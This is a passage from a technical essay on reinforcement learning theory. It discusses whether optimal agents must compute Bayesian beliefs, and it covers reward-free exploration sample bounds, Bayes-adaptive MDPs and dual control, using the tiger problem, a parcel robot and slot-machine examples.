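### How much an optimal agent has to know

The separation theorem therefore shows that beliefs are sufficient for optimal action, but not that they are necessary. Rosas conceded this in the comments, and Nayebi stresses the same point about the classical results in general. That leaves Rosas's stronger claim that any agent close to optimal must compute something as *informative* as the posterior, in whatever form. The counter and the predictive state don't contradict this claim, because we can calculate b from either of them.

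For a single fixed reward, however, the claim is too strong. According to the solution by Kaelbling and colleagues, when an agent has two actions left, the same plan is optimal for every b between 0.61 and 0.98: the agent listens, opens the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left, and otherwise listens again. If tips before the game make one agent 65% confident that the tiger is on the left and another 95% confident, both can reduce what they know to "probably left" and follow this plan without losing any expected reward, even though their posteriors are very different.

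*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) compares the agent with one that sees the state directly. The agent does equally well exactly when a single action is optimal in every state that its history leaves possible, and it then needs to know only which states its history has ruled out. The tiger problem never meets this condition, because the best door depends on where the tiger is. Even at b = 0.97, the agent expects 6.7 points from opening the better door, 3.3 fewer than if it could see the tiger. Storing b more precisely would not recover any of those 3.3 points, because the agent loses them by not having heard more.

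The claim becomes more plausible if the reward can vary. Suppose the agent has one action left and learns only now the penalty for opening the tiger's door. If the penalty is L, opening the right-hand door is better than listening when b is greater than (L − 1) / (L + 10). For L = 100 the threshold is 0.90, so two sounds are enough to justify opening the door but one is not. For L = 500 it is 0.978, so the agent needs a lead of three (b = 0.995) rather than two (b = 0.970). As L increases from 12 without limit, the threshold rises from 0.5 towards 1. An agent that has to be ready for any of these penalties must therefore know b exactly when it is above one half. The same argument with the doors swapped applies when b is below one half.

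This generalises to any finite number of hidden states. If two beliefs differ, some state-dependent payoff has a different expected value under each. An agent offered a choice between this payoff and a fixed sum between the two expected values should take the payoff under one belief and the sum under the other. So an agent that acts optimally for *every* reward defined on the hidden states must distinguish all the beliefs it can reach. If its rewards depend only on what it will observe, it has to distinguish only beliefs that lead to different predictions, as causal states do. Rosas's claim holds for the family of all rewards on hidden states. It holds for rewards on future observations if "as informative as the posterior" means informative about those observations.

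Agents are rarely optimal, and Nayebi proves versions of this result for agents that are only good on average. In one of them, the agent chooses repeatedly between betting on a test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The lottery's chance takes K evenly spaced values, and the share of these values at which the agent prefers the test gives an estimate of the probability it acts on. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

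2δ + 1 / (4K²)

where δ is the average fraction of the achievable success rate that the agent gives up. With ten values and no loss, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent gives up 1%, the limit rises to 0.15, so even a very good agent might have only a rough idea of the probabilities. With K = 1 the lottery is a coin flip and the limit is 0.5, which says nothing about how confident the agent is. Nayebi also shows that this isn't a weakness of the estimate. He constructs two environments in which an agent should make the same choice in every even-odds bet, though the probabilities differ.

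Another of Nayebi's theorems shows how much an agent loses when its memory doesn't separate histories that call for different bets. Take two histories that both end with a sound from the right, one with n = 2 and the other with n = −2. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way on whether the next sound will come from the left. The probability is 0.829 after the first history and 0.171 after the second, so the agent loses about 40% of the achievable success rate, averaged over the two. The theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish n = 1 from n = 2, because it should bet on "left" in both cases, which is why Nayebi calls necessity "task-relative".

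The range of an agent's goals similarly affects what it must know about the dynamics. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) constructs an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome and acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour reveals almost nothing about them. The behaviour of an agent that does well at many goals with several steps reveals more. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to environments with hidden states. The extension is limited because, if every state produces the same observation, an optimal policy need not depend on the dynamics at all.

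### Is the counter a belief?

Someone who insists that optimal agents have beliefs might reply that the counter is a belief written in different units. *Agents Modeling the World*, a section of the same textbook as *Acting with Reasoning*, places no constraint on what a belief state has to record. The reply is therefore trivially true under its definition, which would count even a list of sounds as a belief state.

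Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, discuss a stricter test. An observer has to find a map from the system's internal states to probability distributions such that, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new distribution is the one that Bayes's rule requires. The counter passes. The map is

b = 1 / (1 + (0.15 / 0.85)ⁿ)

and adding one to n has the same effect as conditioning on a sound from the left. When the agent opens a door, n returns to zero and b returns to 0.50, as it should.

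An agent that remembers only the last sound it heard, for example, fails the test in this game. Its memory would have to stand for a probability of 0.85 after one sound from the left and 0.97 after two, but its memory is the same in both cases. Whether a memory counts as a belief also depends on the model the observer assumes. The same agent would pass in a game where the tiger moves to a random door before every sound, because earlier sounds would then be irrelevant to where the tiger is now.

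The counter raises the same problem. If the agent's hearing were right 65% of the time, we could replace 0.85 and 0.15 in the map with 0.65 and 0.35, and the counter would pass again. The state n = 2 would then stand for 0.78 instead of 0.97. The counter's movements fit both readings equally well, but the agent's choices favour 0.97, because it opens a door at n = 2. Opening a door makes sense at 0.97, but at 0.78 the agent would lose almost 15 points on average. The decision-theoretic definition of belief requires both conditioning and a role in explaining choices, and here neither alone would be enough to determine the number.

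Virgo and colleagues accept that beliefs in this sense are partly up to the observer. They prove that when an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. In their theorem, these beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Different observers may attribute different beliefs to the same agent, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers so many systems that being interpretable in this way is weak evidence of anything we would ordinarily call a belief. But Virgo and colleagues hold that the regularities that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

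By these standards the counter is a belief about the tiger. It carries the same information as b, it changes as Bayes's rule requires, and a planner that receives only n and knows the rules of the game can act optimally whatever the penalty for meeting the tiger. But the counter is less adaptable. Suppose a friend, who is right 95% of the time, tells the agent that the tiger is on the left. An agent that stores b multiplies its odds by 19. This is equivalent to hearing about 1.7 sounds from the left, and a counter that moves in whole steps can't record that. Calculating the 1.7 also requires knowing that the agent's hearing is right 85% of the time. An agent that didn't know this accuracy would still reach n = 2 after two sounds from the left, but it couldn't work out that the tiger was on the left with probability 0.97.

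## Exploring without a reward and planning afterwards

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics of its world has to learn them from experience, possibly before anyone has decided what the agent is for. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. Its motivation is practical, since engineers often revise a reward many times before a system behaves as they want, and collecting new data after every revision is wasteful.

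The problem has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an MDP for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It sees each state it reaches but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each state and action at each step, and has to compute a policy from the data it already has. The policy is good enough if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. An opponent who looks for gaps in the data may choose the reward functions, and there may be any number of them. The probability that the agent succeeds on all of them must be at least 1 − p.

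Suppose the parcel robot works in a building with S = 10 rooms, can choose between A = 4 doors in each room, and drives for H = 5 steps per episode. A beacon always shows the robot which room it is in. The robot can earn at most 5 points per episode, and we want its policies to be within ε = 0.1 of the best policy.

### Four steps

Driving at random is a poor way to explore. If a room lies behind four particular doors in a row, and there are four options at each step, random choices lead there once in 256 episodes on average. Each further door quadruples the average wait. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues therefore first learns how to reach different places.

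1. *Learn to reach every room.* For each room and each step, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that room at that step and 0 for everything else. The expected value of this reward is the probability of getting there, so an ordinary learning algorithm that maximises it finds a policy for reaching the room. The building has 50 such targets. "Reward-free" therefore means that no reward comes from outside, since the agent sets plenty of its own.

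2. *Gather data.* In each new episode, the agent picks one of the learned policies at random and records what happens. When it reaches the policy's target, it chooses a door at random, so that the data cover all the doors.

3. *Count.* For every room, door and step, the agent uses the observed frequencies of the next room as probabilities. The result is a table of point estimates, the empirical transition matrix.

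4. *Plan.* When a reward arrives, the agent computes a good policy for it as if the table were exactly right. Any standard planning method will do.

Some rooms may be nearly impossible to reach, and no algorithm can learn much about them. Jin and colleagues call a state at a given step *significant* if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they set δ = ε/(2SH²). In the building, δ is 0.0002, or one episode in 5,000. The agent can ignore targets rarer than this, because even if all 50 were that rare and each were worth the maximum of 5 points, together they would contribute less than 0.05 points on average.

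For significant states, they prove that if any policy goes through a given door at a given step with probability q, the exploring agent does so with probability at least q/(2SAH), which is q/400 here. This guarantee requires a learning algorithm in step 1 that works even for targets that the best policy rarely reaches. They use EULER, which makes smaller errors when the best achievable reward is smaller. An algorithm that was always off by 0.01 would learn nothing about a room that even the best policy reaches only once in 200 episodes.

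Steps 3 and 4 use certainty equivalence again. Unlike the linear controller with fitted dynamics, this agent can't lose an unlimited amount, because even the worst policy loses only 5 points per episode. The number of episodes it needs depends only on S, A, H, ε and p, all of which it knows before it starts.

### Why one model serves every reward

The argument for step 4 is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which relates errors in a model to errors in the values of policies. Take any policy π and any reward. Let V be the policy's expected total reward in the real building and V̂ its expected total reward in the fitted model. Then

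V̂ − V = Σₕ E[ Σₛ′ ( P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₕ(s′ | s, a) ) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ]

Here P and P̂ are the true and fitted dynamics, V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is the reward the model predicts from room s′ onwards, and the expectation is over the rooms and doors the policy actually passes through. The reward for the current step cancels because both calculations use the same reward function. Each step therefore contributes only the error in forecasting the next room, weighted by V̂ₕ₊₁.

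The reward appears only inside V̂ₕ₊₁, which lies between 0 and H − h whatever the reward is. Let η be the largest total variation distance between a row of P̂ and the same row of P, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Step h contributes at most η(H − h) to the error, so the total error is at most ηH(H − 1)/2, which is 10η in the building. If every row is accurate to within 0.01, the model's values are within 0.1 of the true ones for every policy and every reward.

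Accurate value estimates lead to good plans. The best policy for the real building scores at most 0.1 lower in the model. The planner picks a policy that scores at least as high in the model, and that policy scores at most 0.1 lower in the real building than in the model. So the agent loses at most 0.2 points compared with the best policy. If the planner finds only a policy within 0.1 of the model's best, the loss is at most 0.3. Jin and colleagues state their result in this form, with a loss of up to 3ε.

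This simple version requires every row to be accurate, which is impossible for rooms the robot almost never enters. Jin and colleagues avoid this requirement by bounding the error in the values directly. The row for an insignificant room can be completely wrong, because the formula weights its error by the probability of reaching that room. So a model can be good enough for every reward even if parts of it are false.

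### The price of serving every reward

Jin and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that any algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε². An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only SAH²/ε², which is lower than that minimum by a factor of S, the number of rooms. In the building, the minimum is 1,000,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for an agent that knows its reward.

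*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this factor by saying that an agent with a known reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factor of S also appears when the agent has no choice about where to explore. In the world at the core of the lower bound, only one state has unknown transitions. Each action there leads to one of many other states with nearly equal probabilities, and the agent then stays in the state it reaches.

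Suppose a door leads to each of ten rooms with probability 0.1, and the robot goes through it 100 times. If the reward gives one point in each of five rooms chosen beforehand, the true expected reward is 0.5, and the robot's estimate is typically off by about 0.04. Now suppose an opponent looks at the robot's data first and gives one point in exactly those rooms that the robot visited more than ten times. The estimate is then too high by about 0.12 on average, which is three times the earlier error. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of trips, so the robot needs about nine times as many trips to bring its error against the opponent down to 0.04.

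Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two difficulties. The commenter under Rosas's post appears to have cited their theorem. In *reward-agnostic* exploration, the agent explores without knowing the reward, but the possible rewards form a fixed list, chosen independently of the data and at most polynomially long in S, A and H. Their algorithm then needs about H³SA/ε² episodes if ε is small enough. If the reward can be anything, including one chosen by an adversary, it needs H³S²A/ε².

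The first of these numbers is the best possible even for an agent that knows its single reward from the start, provided that the dynamics may differ from step to step, which accounts for the additional factor of H. So an agent needs almost no extra data to explore without knowing its reward. It does need extra data for a guarantee that covers every reward, including those that exploit chance patterns in its data. Jin and colleagues had left open whether a reward fixed in advance but hidden during exploration would require less data.

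| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Dynamics may vary by step | Episodes | In the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known from the start | no | SAH²/ε² | 100,000 |
| Any (lower bound, Jin and colleagues) | no | S²AH²/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| One, known from the start | yes | SAH³/ε² | 500,000 |
| A fixed list, unknown during exploration (Li and colleagues) | yes | SAH³/ε² | 500,000 |
| Any (Li and colleagues) | yes | S²AH³/ε² | 5,000,000 |
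| Any (Jin and colleagues) | yes | S²AH⁵/ε² | 125,000,000 |

The formulas are better guides to how the required number of episodes grows than to how many a real robot would need. The full bound of Jin and colleagues has a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, which comes to about 31 billion episodes in the building and remains the larger of the two terms until ε falls below 0.0004. The conditions Li and colleagues set for their algorithm imply that its low rates apply only from about H¹¹S⁷A⁷ episodes onwards, or 8 × 10¹⁸ in the building. They acknowledge this problem and name removing it as a goal for future work.

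A table with one row for each state is useless in large worlds. Wagenmaker and colleagues study *linear MDPs*, in which the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. About d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough for every reward in a linear MDP, while even an agent with a known reward may need d²H²/ε², so the two numbers differ only by powers of H. This is consistent with the result for tables. The building is a linear MDP with d = SA = 40, so d² is 1,600, whereas S²A is 400 and SA is 40. The class of all linear MDPs with 40 features contains problems harder than any ten-room building, with or without a known reward.

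### What the planner receives

The planner of Jin and colleagues uses only the fitted table. Li and colleagues give theirs more to work with. Their agent first chooses a mixture of policies that maximises the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of the logarithm of the estimated probability of a visit. The logarithm drops steeply near zero, so the best mixture doesn't neglect anything the agent can reach. When the reward arrives, the planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus the predicted future reward, minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of visits N grows. Without constants and logarithms, the penalty is

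√(variance / N) + H / N

where the variance is that of the predicted value of the next state.

Suppose the model predicts 3.0 points for a door that the robot has tried 4 times and 2.8 points for one it has tried 400 times, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The penalties are 1.75 and 0.06, so the scores are 1.25 and 2.74, and the planner picks the second door. A planner that used only the fitted table would pick the first. This pessimism protects the agent from chance errors in small samples, which matters because a planner that searches for the highest prediction tends to pick one that chance has inflated.

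The fitted table and the visit counts together show how often each door led to each room. Given a prior, a Bayesian could use them to compute a posterior over the dynamics. Li and colleagues don't do this, but their planner subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in each estimate. Wagenmaker and colleagues' planner adds a bonus for uncertainty instead. Both approaches can work because the exploration phase is supposed to make the uncertainty small wherever it matters.

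Planning can also do without any of this. In *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) require the agent to give the planner only a single model. The planner can't look at the data, and it may be any planner that solves known MDPs well. They assume that the true dynamics are a blend of d known models with unknown weights. For example, the robot's wheels might behave partly as they do on a dry floor, partly as on a wet one and partly as on a waxed one.

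The agent of Chen and colleagues explores by rewarding itself for going where its predictions could still be most wrong, using whichever valuation of the next state makes the possible error largest. It estimates the weights by regression, but the estimates may not give valid probabilities. A weight of −0.1 for the waxed floor, for example, could lead to negative ones. The agent therefore finishes by looking for weights that give proper probabilities and lie within the region the data still allow, and it passes the resulting model to the planner. About d²H³/ε² episodes are enough if d is at least H and ε is small, and no algorithm can do better, even one whose planner sees all the data. One of the optimisation problems the agent must solve is computationally hard in general, and a known shortcut for it raises the number of episodes by a factor of d.

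In this variant, the agent uses its uncertainty to guide exploration but does not pass it on to the planner. This does little harm, because the agent stops exploring only once it has enough data for the model to be safe to plan with. If someone cut exploration short, the planner would receive a model in the same format, with nothing in it to show that it was based on less data.

### When the state is hidden

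In all these results, the agent sees its state. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extends reward-free exploration to POMDPs, where the agent never sees the state and has to learn both the dynamics and the reliability of its observations. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with their length. The paper's basic version therefore assumes that different belief states lead to different distributions over observations. The tiger problem violates this assumption if the agent's hearing is right only half the time, because the agent is then equally likely to hear the tiger on the left or the right, wherever the tiger is.

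Their agent maintains a set of models. A model stays in the set as long as its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, is close enough to that of the best model. In each round, the agent finds the policy for which the predictions of two models in the set differ most, follows it, and removes the models that now fit the data too poorly. At the end, it returns an arbitrary member of the set.

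Suppose an agent in the tiger problem knows everything except whether its hearing is right 85% or 65% of the time. A single sound can't help it tell which, since both models give each side a probability of one half. But two sounds in the same round agree with probability 0.745 under the 85% model and 0.545 under the 65% model, so the agent should listen at least twice before it opens a door. If the sounds agree in 74 of 100 such rounds, the log-likelihood of the 65% model is about 8 lower than that of the 85% model, so the agent rules out the 65% model if the permitted gap is 5.

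The algorithm can return any of the remaining models, even if another fits the data better, as long as the largest disagreement between any two of them is tiny for every policy. By the same reasoning as in the simulation lemma, it then hardly matters which one the planner uses. Liu and colleagues point out that several POMDPs can describe the same observable process, so the data may not determine the hidden states. For example, a model in which the agent's hearing is right 15% of the time predicts the same sounds as one in which it is right 85% of the time, with the names of the two tiger positions swapped. After two sounds from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 under the 85% model and 0.03 under the 15% model. A planner can use either model if the reward depends only on sounds and actions, but if the reward depends on where the tiger is, somebody has to say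 which hidden state is which.

This agent treats uncertainty about the current state differently from uncertainty about the dynamics. A planner can use the returned model to compute belief states by Bayes's rule, exactly as in the original tiger problem. For the dynamics, the agent has a set of models without probabilities while it learns, and a single model afterwards.

### Two kinds of independence from the reward

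The commenter presented reward-free exploration as a stronger form of separation. In both results something is independent of the reward, but it is a different thing in each.

According to the separation principle, the reward doesn't affect what an agent should conclude from its evidence, though it usually affects what evidence the agent gathers. If opening the tiger's door carried no penalty, the agent would open a door straight away instead of listening. It would still compute b with the same formula, but from fewer sounds.

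In reward-free exploration, the evidence an agent gathers doesn't depend on the reward, but the conclusions it draws from that evidence may. For each new reward, the planner of Wagenmaker and colleagues fits the value of each action directly to the recorded data by regression, without ever estimating the transition probabilities. After exploring, this agent therefore has a well-chosen set of records but no reusable world model.

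So neither kind of independence implies the other. The algorithms of Jin and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues have both kinds, because the agent ignores the reward when it collects data and when it fits the model. Unlike the separation principle, these algorithms don't require the agent to know the dynamics at the start.

The guarantee for exploration is weaker in other respects. The separation theorem is exact, while exploration leaves a loss of up to ε and a probability p of failing altogether. The separation theorem also covers everything from the first step on, including the decision how long to listen, while the exploration theorems cover only the planning phase. If one of the robot's doors opens onto a staircase, the robot may fall down it several times while exploring, and none of the bounds count those falls. The theorems show that an agent can plan well after exploring, but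 not that exploring first was a good idea, and it probably wasn't for an agent that knows it will only ever deliver parcels between two rooms.

The robot with the beacon also has no hidden state to form beliefs about. Its belief state would put probability one on the room it can see, so it would not need a filter. The robot is uncertain only about the dynamics, which Rosas's derivation takes as given. His argument for beliefs therefore doesn't apply to this robot, and the exploration theorem can't strengthen it. The version by Liu and colleagues does involve hidden states, but the exploration there serves to find the model, and the argument for computing belief states from that model is the same as before.

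The commenter is right that what exploration produces need not be Bayesian. The theorems use no prior and guarantee that, whatever the building is like, the procedure leads to good policies with probability at least 1 − p. This probability is over the data the robot might collect, as judged before the first trip, whereas a posterior is a distribution over the dynamics given the data the robot did collect. Suppose the robot has gone through the door onto the ramp four times and stopped in room B each time. Its fitted probability of B is 1. The theorems imply that an unlucky run like this will seldom matter after enough episodes, but they don't give the probability that this particular run was unlucky. An agent with a prior could compute that probability from the same data, though whether this would improve its decisions is a separate question.

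### What exploration justifies on its own terms

For an agent that may receive any reward, the theorems offer the same kind of justification as the separation principle. They show that the agent can act well by first learning the dynamics without regard to reward and then planning with what it has learned. As with the separation principle, this structure is sufficient but not necessary.

The argument for the lower bound runs in the other direction, from good policies to information about the dynamics. Suppose two doors lead to the same ten rooms with slightly different probabilities. If a reward gives one point in five of the rooms, a good policy takes the door more likely to lead to one of those five. There are 252 ways to choose the five rooms, and an agent that picks the better door for all of them reveals a good deal about how the doors differ. Jin and colleagues use rewards of this kind.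 They could not directly prove that success requires an accurate estimate of every probability, but they show that near-optimal policies for enough rewards would let an observer identify the true dynamics from an exponentially long list of candidates. An agent with a single reward need not have acquired this information, but an agent that is ready for every reward must have acquired it in some form, just as an agent in the tiger problem that is ready for every penalty must know b.

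This supports attributing a world model to such an agent, in the sense that it has information about the dynamics and uses it to choose actions, whatever its goal. The planner also weights outcomes by the numbers in the fitted table, so these numbers play part of the role that defines beliefs in decision theory. The theorems don't require the agent to revise the numbers by conditioning or, once exploration is over, to record how far it should trust them.

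They also depend on what counts as a state, which someone other than the agent has to decide before the exploration starts. "Any reward" means any function of the state, the action and the step. If the robot's state is only its room, this excludes a reward for bringing a parcel from room A to room C, because the beacon shows the same thing whether or not the robot is carrying the parcel.

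## Two slot machines: treating the unknown dynamics as part of the hidden state

An agent that has to earn rewards while it learns can earn less if it plans with a fitted model that doesn't record how uncertain its estimates are. Suppose an agent has two pulls and can choose either of two slot machines for each. The first pays one point with probability 0.55, and the agent knows this. The second pays one point with an unknown probability p, which is part of the dynamics if a win counts as a state. The agent wants the highest expected total.

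The prior over p is a *Beta distribution*, which has two parameters. It starts as Beta(1,1), which makes every p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each win adds one to the first parameter, and each loss adds one to the second. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, so a win on the first play of the unknown machine raises the mean from 1/2 to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

Two pulls of the known machine are worth 1.10. If the agent starts with the unknown machine, it expects only 0.5 from that pull. After a win it stays, for an expected 0.667, and after a loss it switches, for 0.55. The total is

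0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

so it should try the unknown machine first. Now suppose its prior is Beta(100,100), as if it had already seen 99 wins and 99 losses. A win then moves the mean only from 0.5 to 0.502, so the agent goes back to the known machine whatever happens. Trying the unknown machine first is now worth 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, and the agent should stay with the known one.

Both priors give the same point estimate, 0.5, but they lead to opposite best actions. A planner that receives only the 0.5 has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The point estimate of the dynamics is therefore not a sufficient statistic, just as the best guess about the tiger was not.

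### One belief about state and dynamics

We can extend the separation principle to this problem by counting the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state. They are an unusual part because they never change. Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration*, traces the idea to what the mathematician Richard Bellman called adaptive control processes. J. J. Martin developed it in the 1960s, and Michael Duff named the resulting problem the *Bayes-adaptive MDP* in 2002.

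If the agent sees its ordinary state s, it is uncertain only about the dynamics, and its belief b is a posterior over models. The pair (s, b) is the state of the new problem. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, give the equation for its best achievable value:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T̄(s′ | s, a, b) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

T̄ is the transition probability averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent sees the move from s to s′. For example, if the robot with the uniform prior ends up in room B on three of its first four trips over the ramp, its belief is Beta(4,2). If the next trip also ends in B, its belief becomes Beta(5,2).

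The prediction for the next step uses only the mean of the belief. The rest of b matters only through b′, because new evidence moves a wide distribution but hardly moves a narrow one. If we replace b′ with b in the equation, we get what *EUBRL* (2025) calls the mean MDP, in which the planner assumes that its belief will not change. This is certainty equivalence again. In the slot-machine game, such a planner stays with the known machine under either prior, so even if it refits its model after every pull, it gets no new data about the unknown machine.

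When the ordinary state is hidden too, the belief has to cover state and dynamics jointly. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem doesn't know whether its hearing is right 85% or 65% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. After two sounds from the left, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.89 that the tiger is on the left and 0.58 that the agent has the better hearing. The two probabilities have to be computed together, because agreement between the sounds is also evidence about the agent's hearing. An agent that knew it had the better hearing could now open the right-hand door, but this agent would lose 2.4 points on average by opening it, so it should listen again.

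So the separation theorem for POMDPs extends to unknown dynamics. The agent can compute a posterior over everything it doesn't know without using the reward, and then choose actions based on that posterior alone. A world model that takes the form of such a posterior is a Bayesian belief in the full sense.

### Dual control

In control theory, the same idea is called *dual control*, a term Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960–61. An action changes both the world and what the agent will learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a driver on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to test the grip, which makes the first session slower.

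*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) analyses a linear system in which the effect of the controls is uncertain. We can apply its formulas to the robot in front of the lift. Let x be the robot's position in metres east of the lift and u its control. Its next position is x′ = x + bu + w, where b is unknown and the bumps w have variance 1. The sensor is perfect. The robot starts at x = 2, and its goal is to minimise x′² + u². Its belief about b has mean 1 and variance σ².

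A certainty-equivalent controller assumes that b is 1 and chooses u = −1. A *cautious* controller averages the cost over the belief and chooses u = −2 / (2 + σ²). If σ² is 100, it moves only 2 centimetres, because with such uncertain wheels any larger move might end far from the lift. But the variance after the move is

σ² / (1 + u²σ²)

which comes to 0.99 for the certainty-equivalent controller and 96 for the cautious one. The cautious robot has learned almost nothing, so it will be just as cautious in the next step. Klenske and Hennig describe this as the "turn-off phenomenon". The certainty-equivalent controller learns more, but only by accident. At x = 0 it stands still and learns nothing about b.

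In the LQG problem with known dynamics, the variance didn't depend on the robot's actions. Here the variance formula includes the action u, so the robot has a reason to move in order to learn. Klenske and Hennig show that this reason first appears when two steps remain. With only one step left, the cautious controller is optimal, because the robot has no later step in which to use what it learns. They found no closed formula for two steps, so they estimated the expected cost by sampling. In their example, the cost is lowest at two moves, one on either side of zero, so either move is better than standing still.

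### What the information is worth

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) defines the value of information as the increase in the agent's expected return due to what it has learned. Watching television may teach an agent a great deal, but the value is zero if none of it helps the agent earn more. In the slot-machine game with the uniform prior, one pull of the unknown machine raises the expected reward from the second pull from 0.55 to 0.608. The value of the information is therefore 0.058, and the agent gives up 0.05 in expected reward on the first pull to get it. With the Beta(100,100) prior, the pull still changes the agent's belief slightly, but no outcome would change its next choice, so the value of the information is zero.

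The value of trying the unknown machine depends on the known machine's payoff probability and on how many pulls remain. The table gives the highest such probability at which the agent should still try the unknown machine.

| Pulls left | Prior Beta(1,1) | Prior Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.501 |

If the known machine paid 0.56 instead of 0.55, an agent with a uniform prior should ignore the unknown machine when it has two pulls but try it when it has three.

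A reward-free explorer whose task is to estimate p with a standard error of at most 0.05 may need 100 pulls, regardless of what the other machine pays or how many pulls come later. The Bayes-adaptive agent, by contrast, explores only when it expects to gain more reward later than it gives up now. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It treats exploration as a complementary task and defines additional rewards on the agent's belief about the dynamics, so its agent is Bayesian but also seeks information for its own sake.

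With enough data, it no longer matters whether the planner receives a posterior or a point estimate. Dimitrakakis shows this with two bounds on the Bayes-optimal value. It is at least what the best policy for the mean model would earn, and at most what an agent would earn on average if it knew the true model from the start. For two pulls, the bounds are 1.10 and 1.30 under Beta(1,1) but 1.10 and 1.102 under Beta(100,100). In the second case, exploration could add at most 0.002.

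The mean is also enough for the last pull, when there is no further learning to plan for, but it is not enough for every plan that rules out further learning. Suppose a delivery succeeds only if the robot stops in room B on two separate trips over the ramp, and its prior over the probability of stopping in B is uniform. The mean model gives a success rate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The true expected success rate is 1/3, because stopping in B on the first trip makes it more likely that the robot will do so on the second. With a Beta(100,100) prior, the mean model gives 0.250 and the true expected rate is 0.251.

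The posterior matters most when data are scarce and the agent suffers the consequences of its mistakes. Klenske and Hennig give the example of controlling a single ongoing process, where nobody resets the system to a known state after a failed experiment. Reward-free exploration assumes such a reset at the start of every episode.

### The size of the belief space

Storing a posterior can take little memory. For a table of rooms and doors, the agent can use *Dirichlet distributions*, which extend the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It only needs to count how many times each door led to each room. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) shows that an agent can maintain such a posterior with essentially the same resources as a point estimate.

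Planning takes a lot of computation because the agent has to consider every belief it might come to hold. In the ten-room building, there are 4 doors and 10 possible next rooms at each step, so looking five steps ahead means considering about 100 million sequences. The belief itself also becomes hard to compute when no simple family of distributions fits the dynamics. De Vries, He and colleagues (2026) write in *VariBASed* that obtaining the belief and planning with it are both typically intractable. Their method learns an approximate belief and searches over sampled futures, and on a single GPU it needed less data and computing time than earlier methods.

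Much of the literature consists of substitutes that take less computation. The algorithm of Araya-López and colleagues, BOLT, plans as if it had already seen a few extra transitions of its own choosing. Suppose it adds two imaginary wins on the unknown machine. Under Beta(1,1), the estimate of p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the agent tries the machine. Under Beta(100,100), the estimate rises only to 0.505, so the agent doesn't try it. Araya-López and colleagues prove that, with high probability, BOLT's policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

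Dearden and colleagues instead add a bonus to each action's expected value, equal to the average amount the agent would gain by learning the action's true value. Under the uniform prior, knowing p exactly would raise the expected reward of the second pull from 0.55 to 0.651, so the unknown machine scores 0.5 + 0.101 = 0.601 and the agent chooses it. Under Beta(100,100) it scores 0.501, and the agent chooses the known machine. The bonus overstates the benefit of exploring, because a single pull doesn't reveal p. In larger problems, they estimate the bonus by drawing models from the posterior, solving each one and comparing the results.

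The experiments used two mazes, with 18 and 56 states. The agent earned 1 point for bringing a flag to the goal and lost 10 for entering a trap, and each move went sideways with probability 0.1. The Bayesian agents were compared with prioritized sweeping, which plans with a point estimate and had its exploration setting tuned for each maze. Over 10 runs in the smaller maze, the Bayesian agents earned more unless they used very few sampled models. They stopped visiting the trap after a few bad experiences, although they were still uncertain about it. In the larger maze, their advantage came early in learning. The most accurate sampling method performed best there but needed about ten times as much computation as a version that repairs old samples. Both mazes are tiny, and the experiments don't show how far the agents were from Bayes-optimal.

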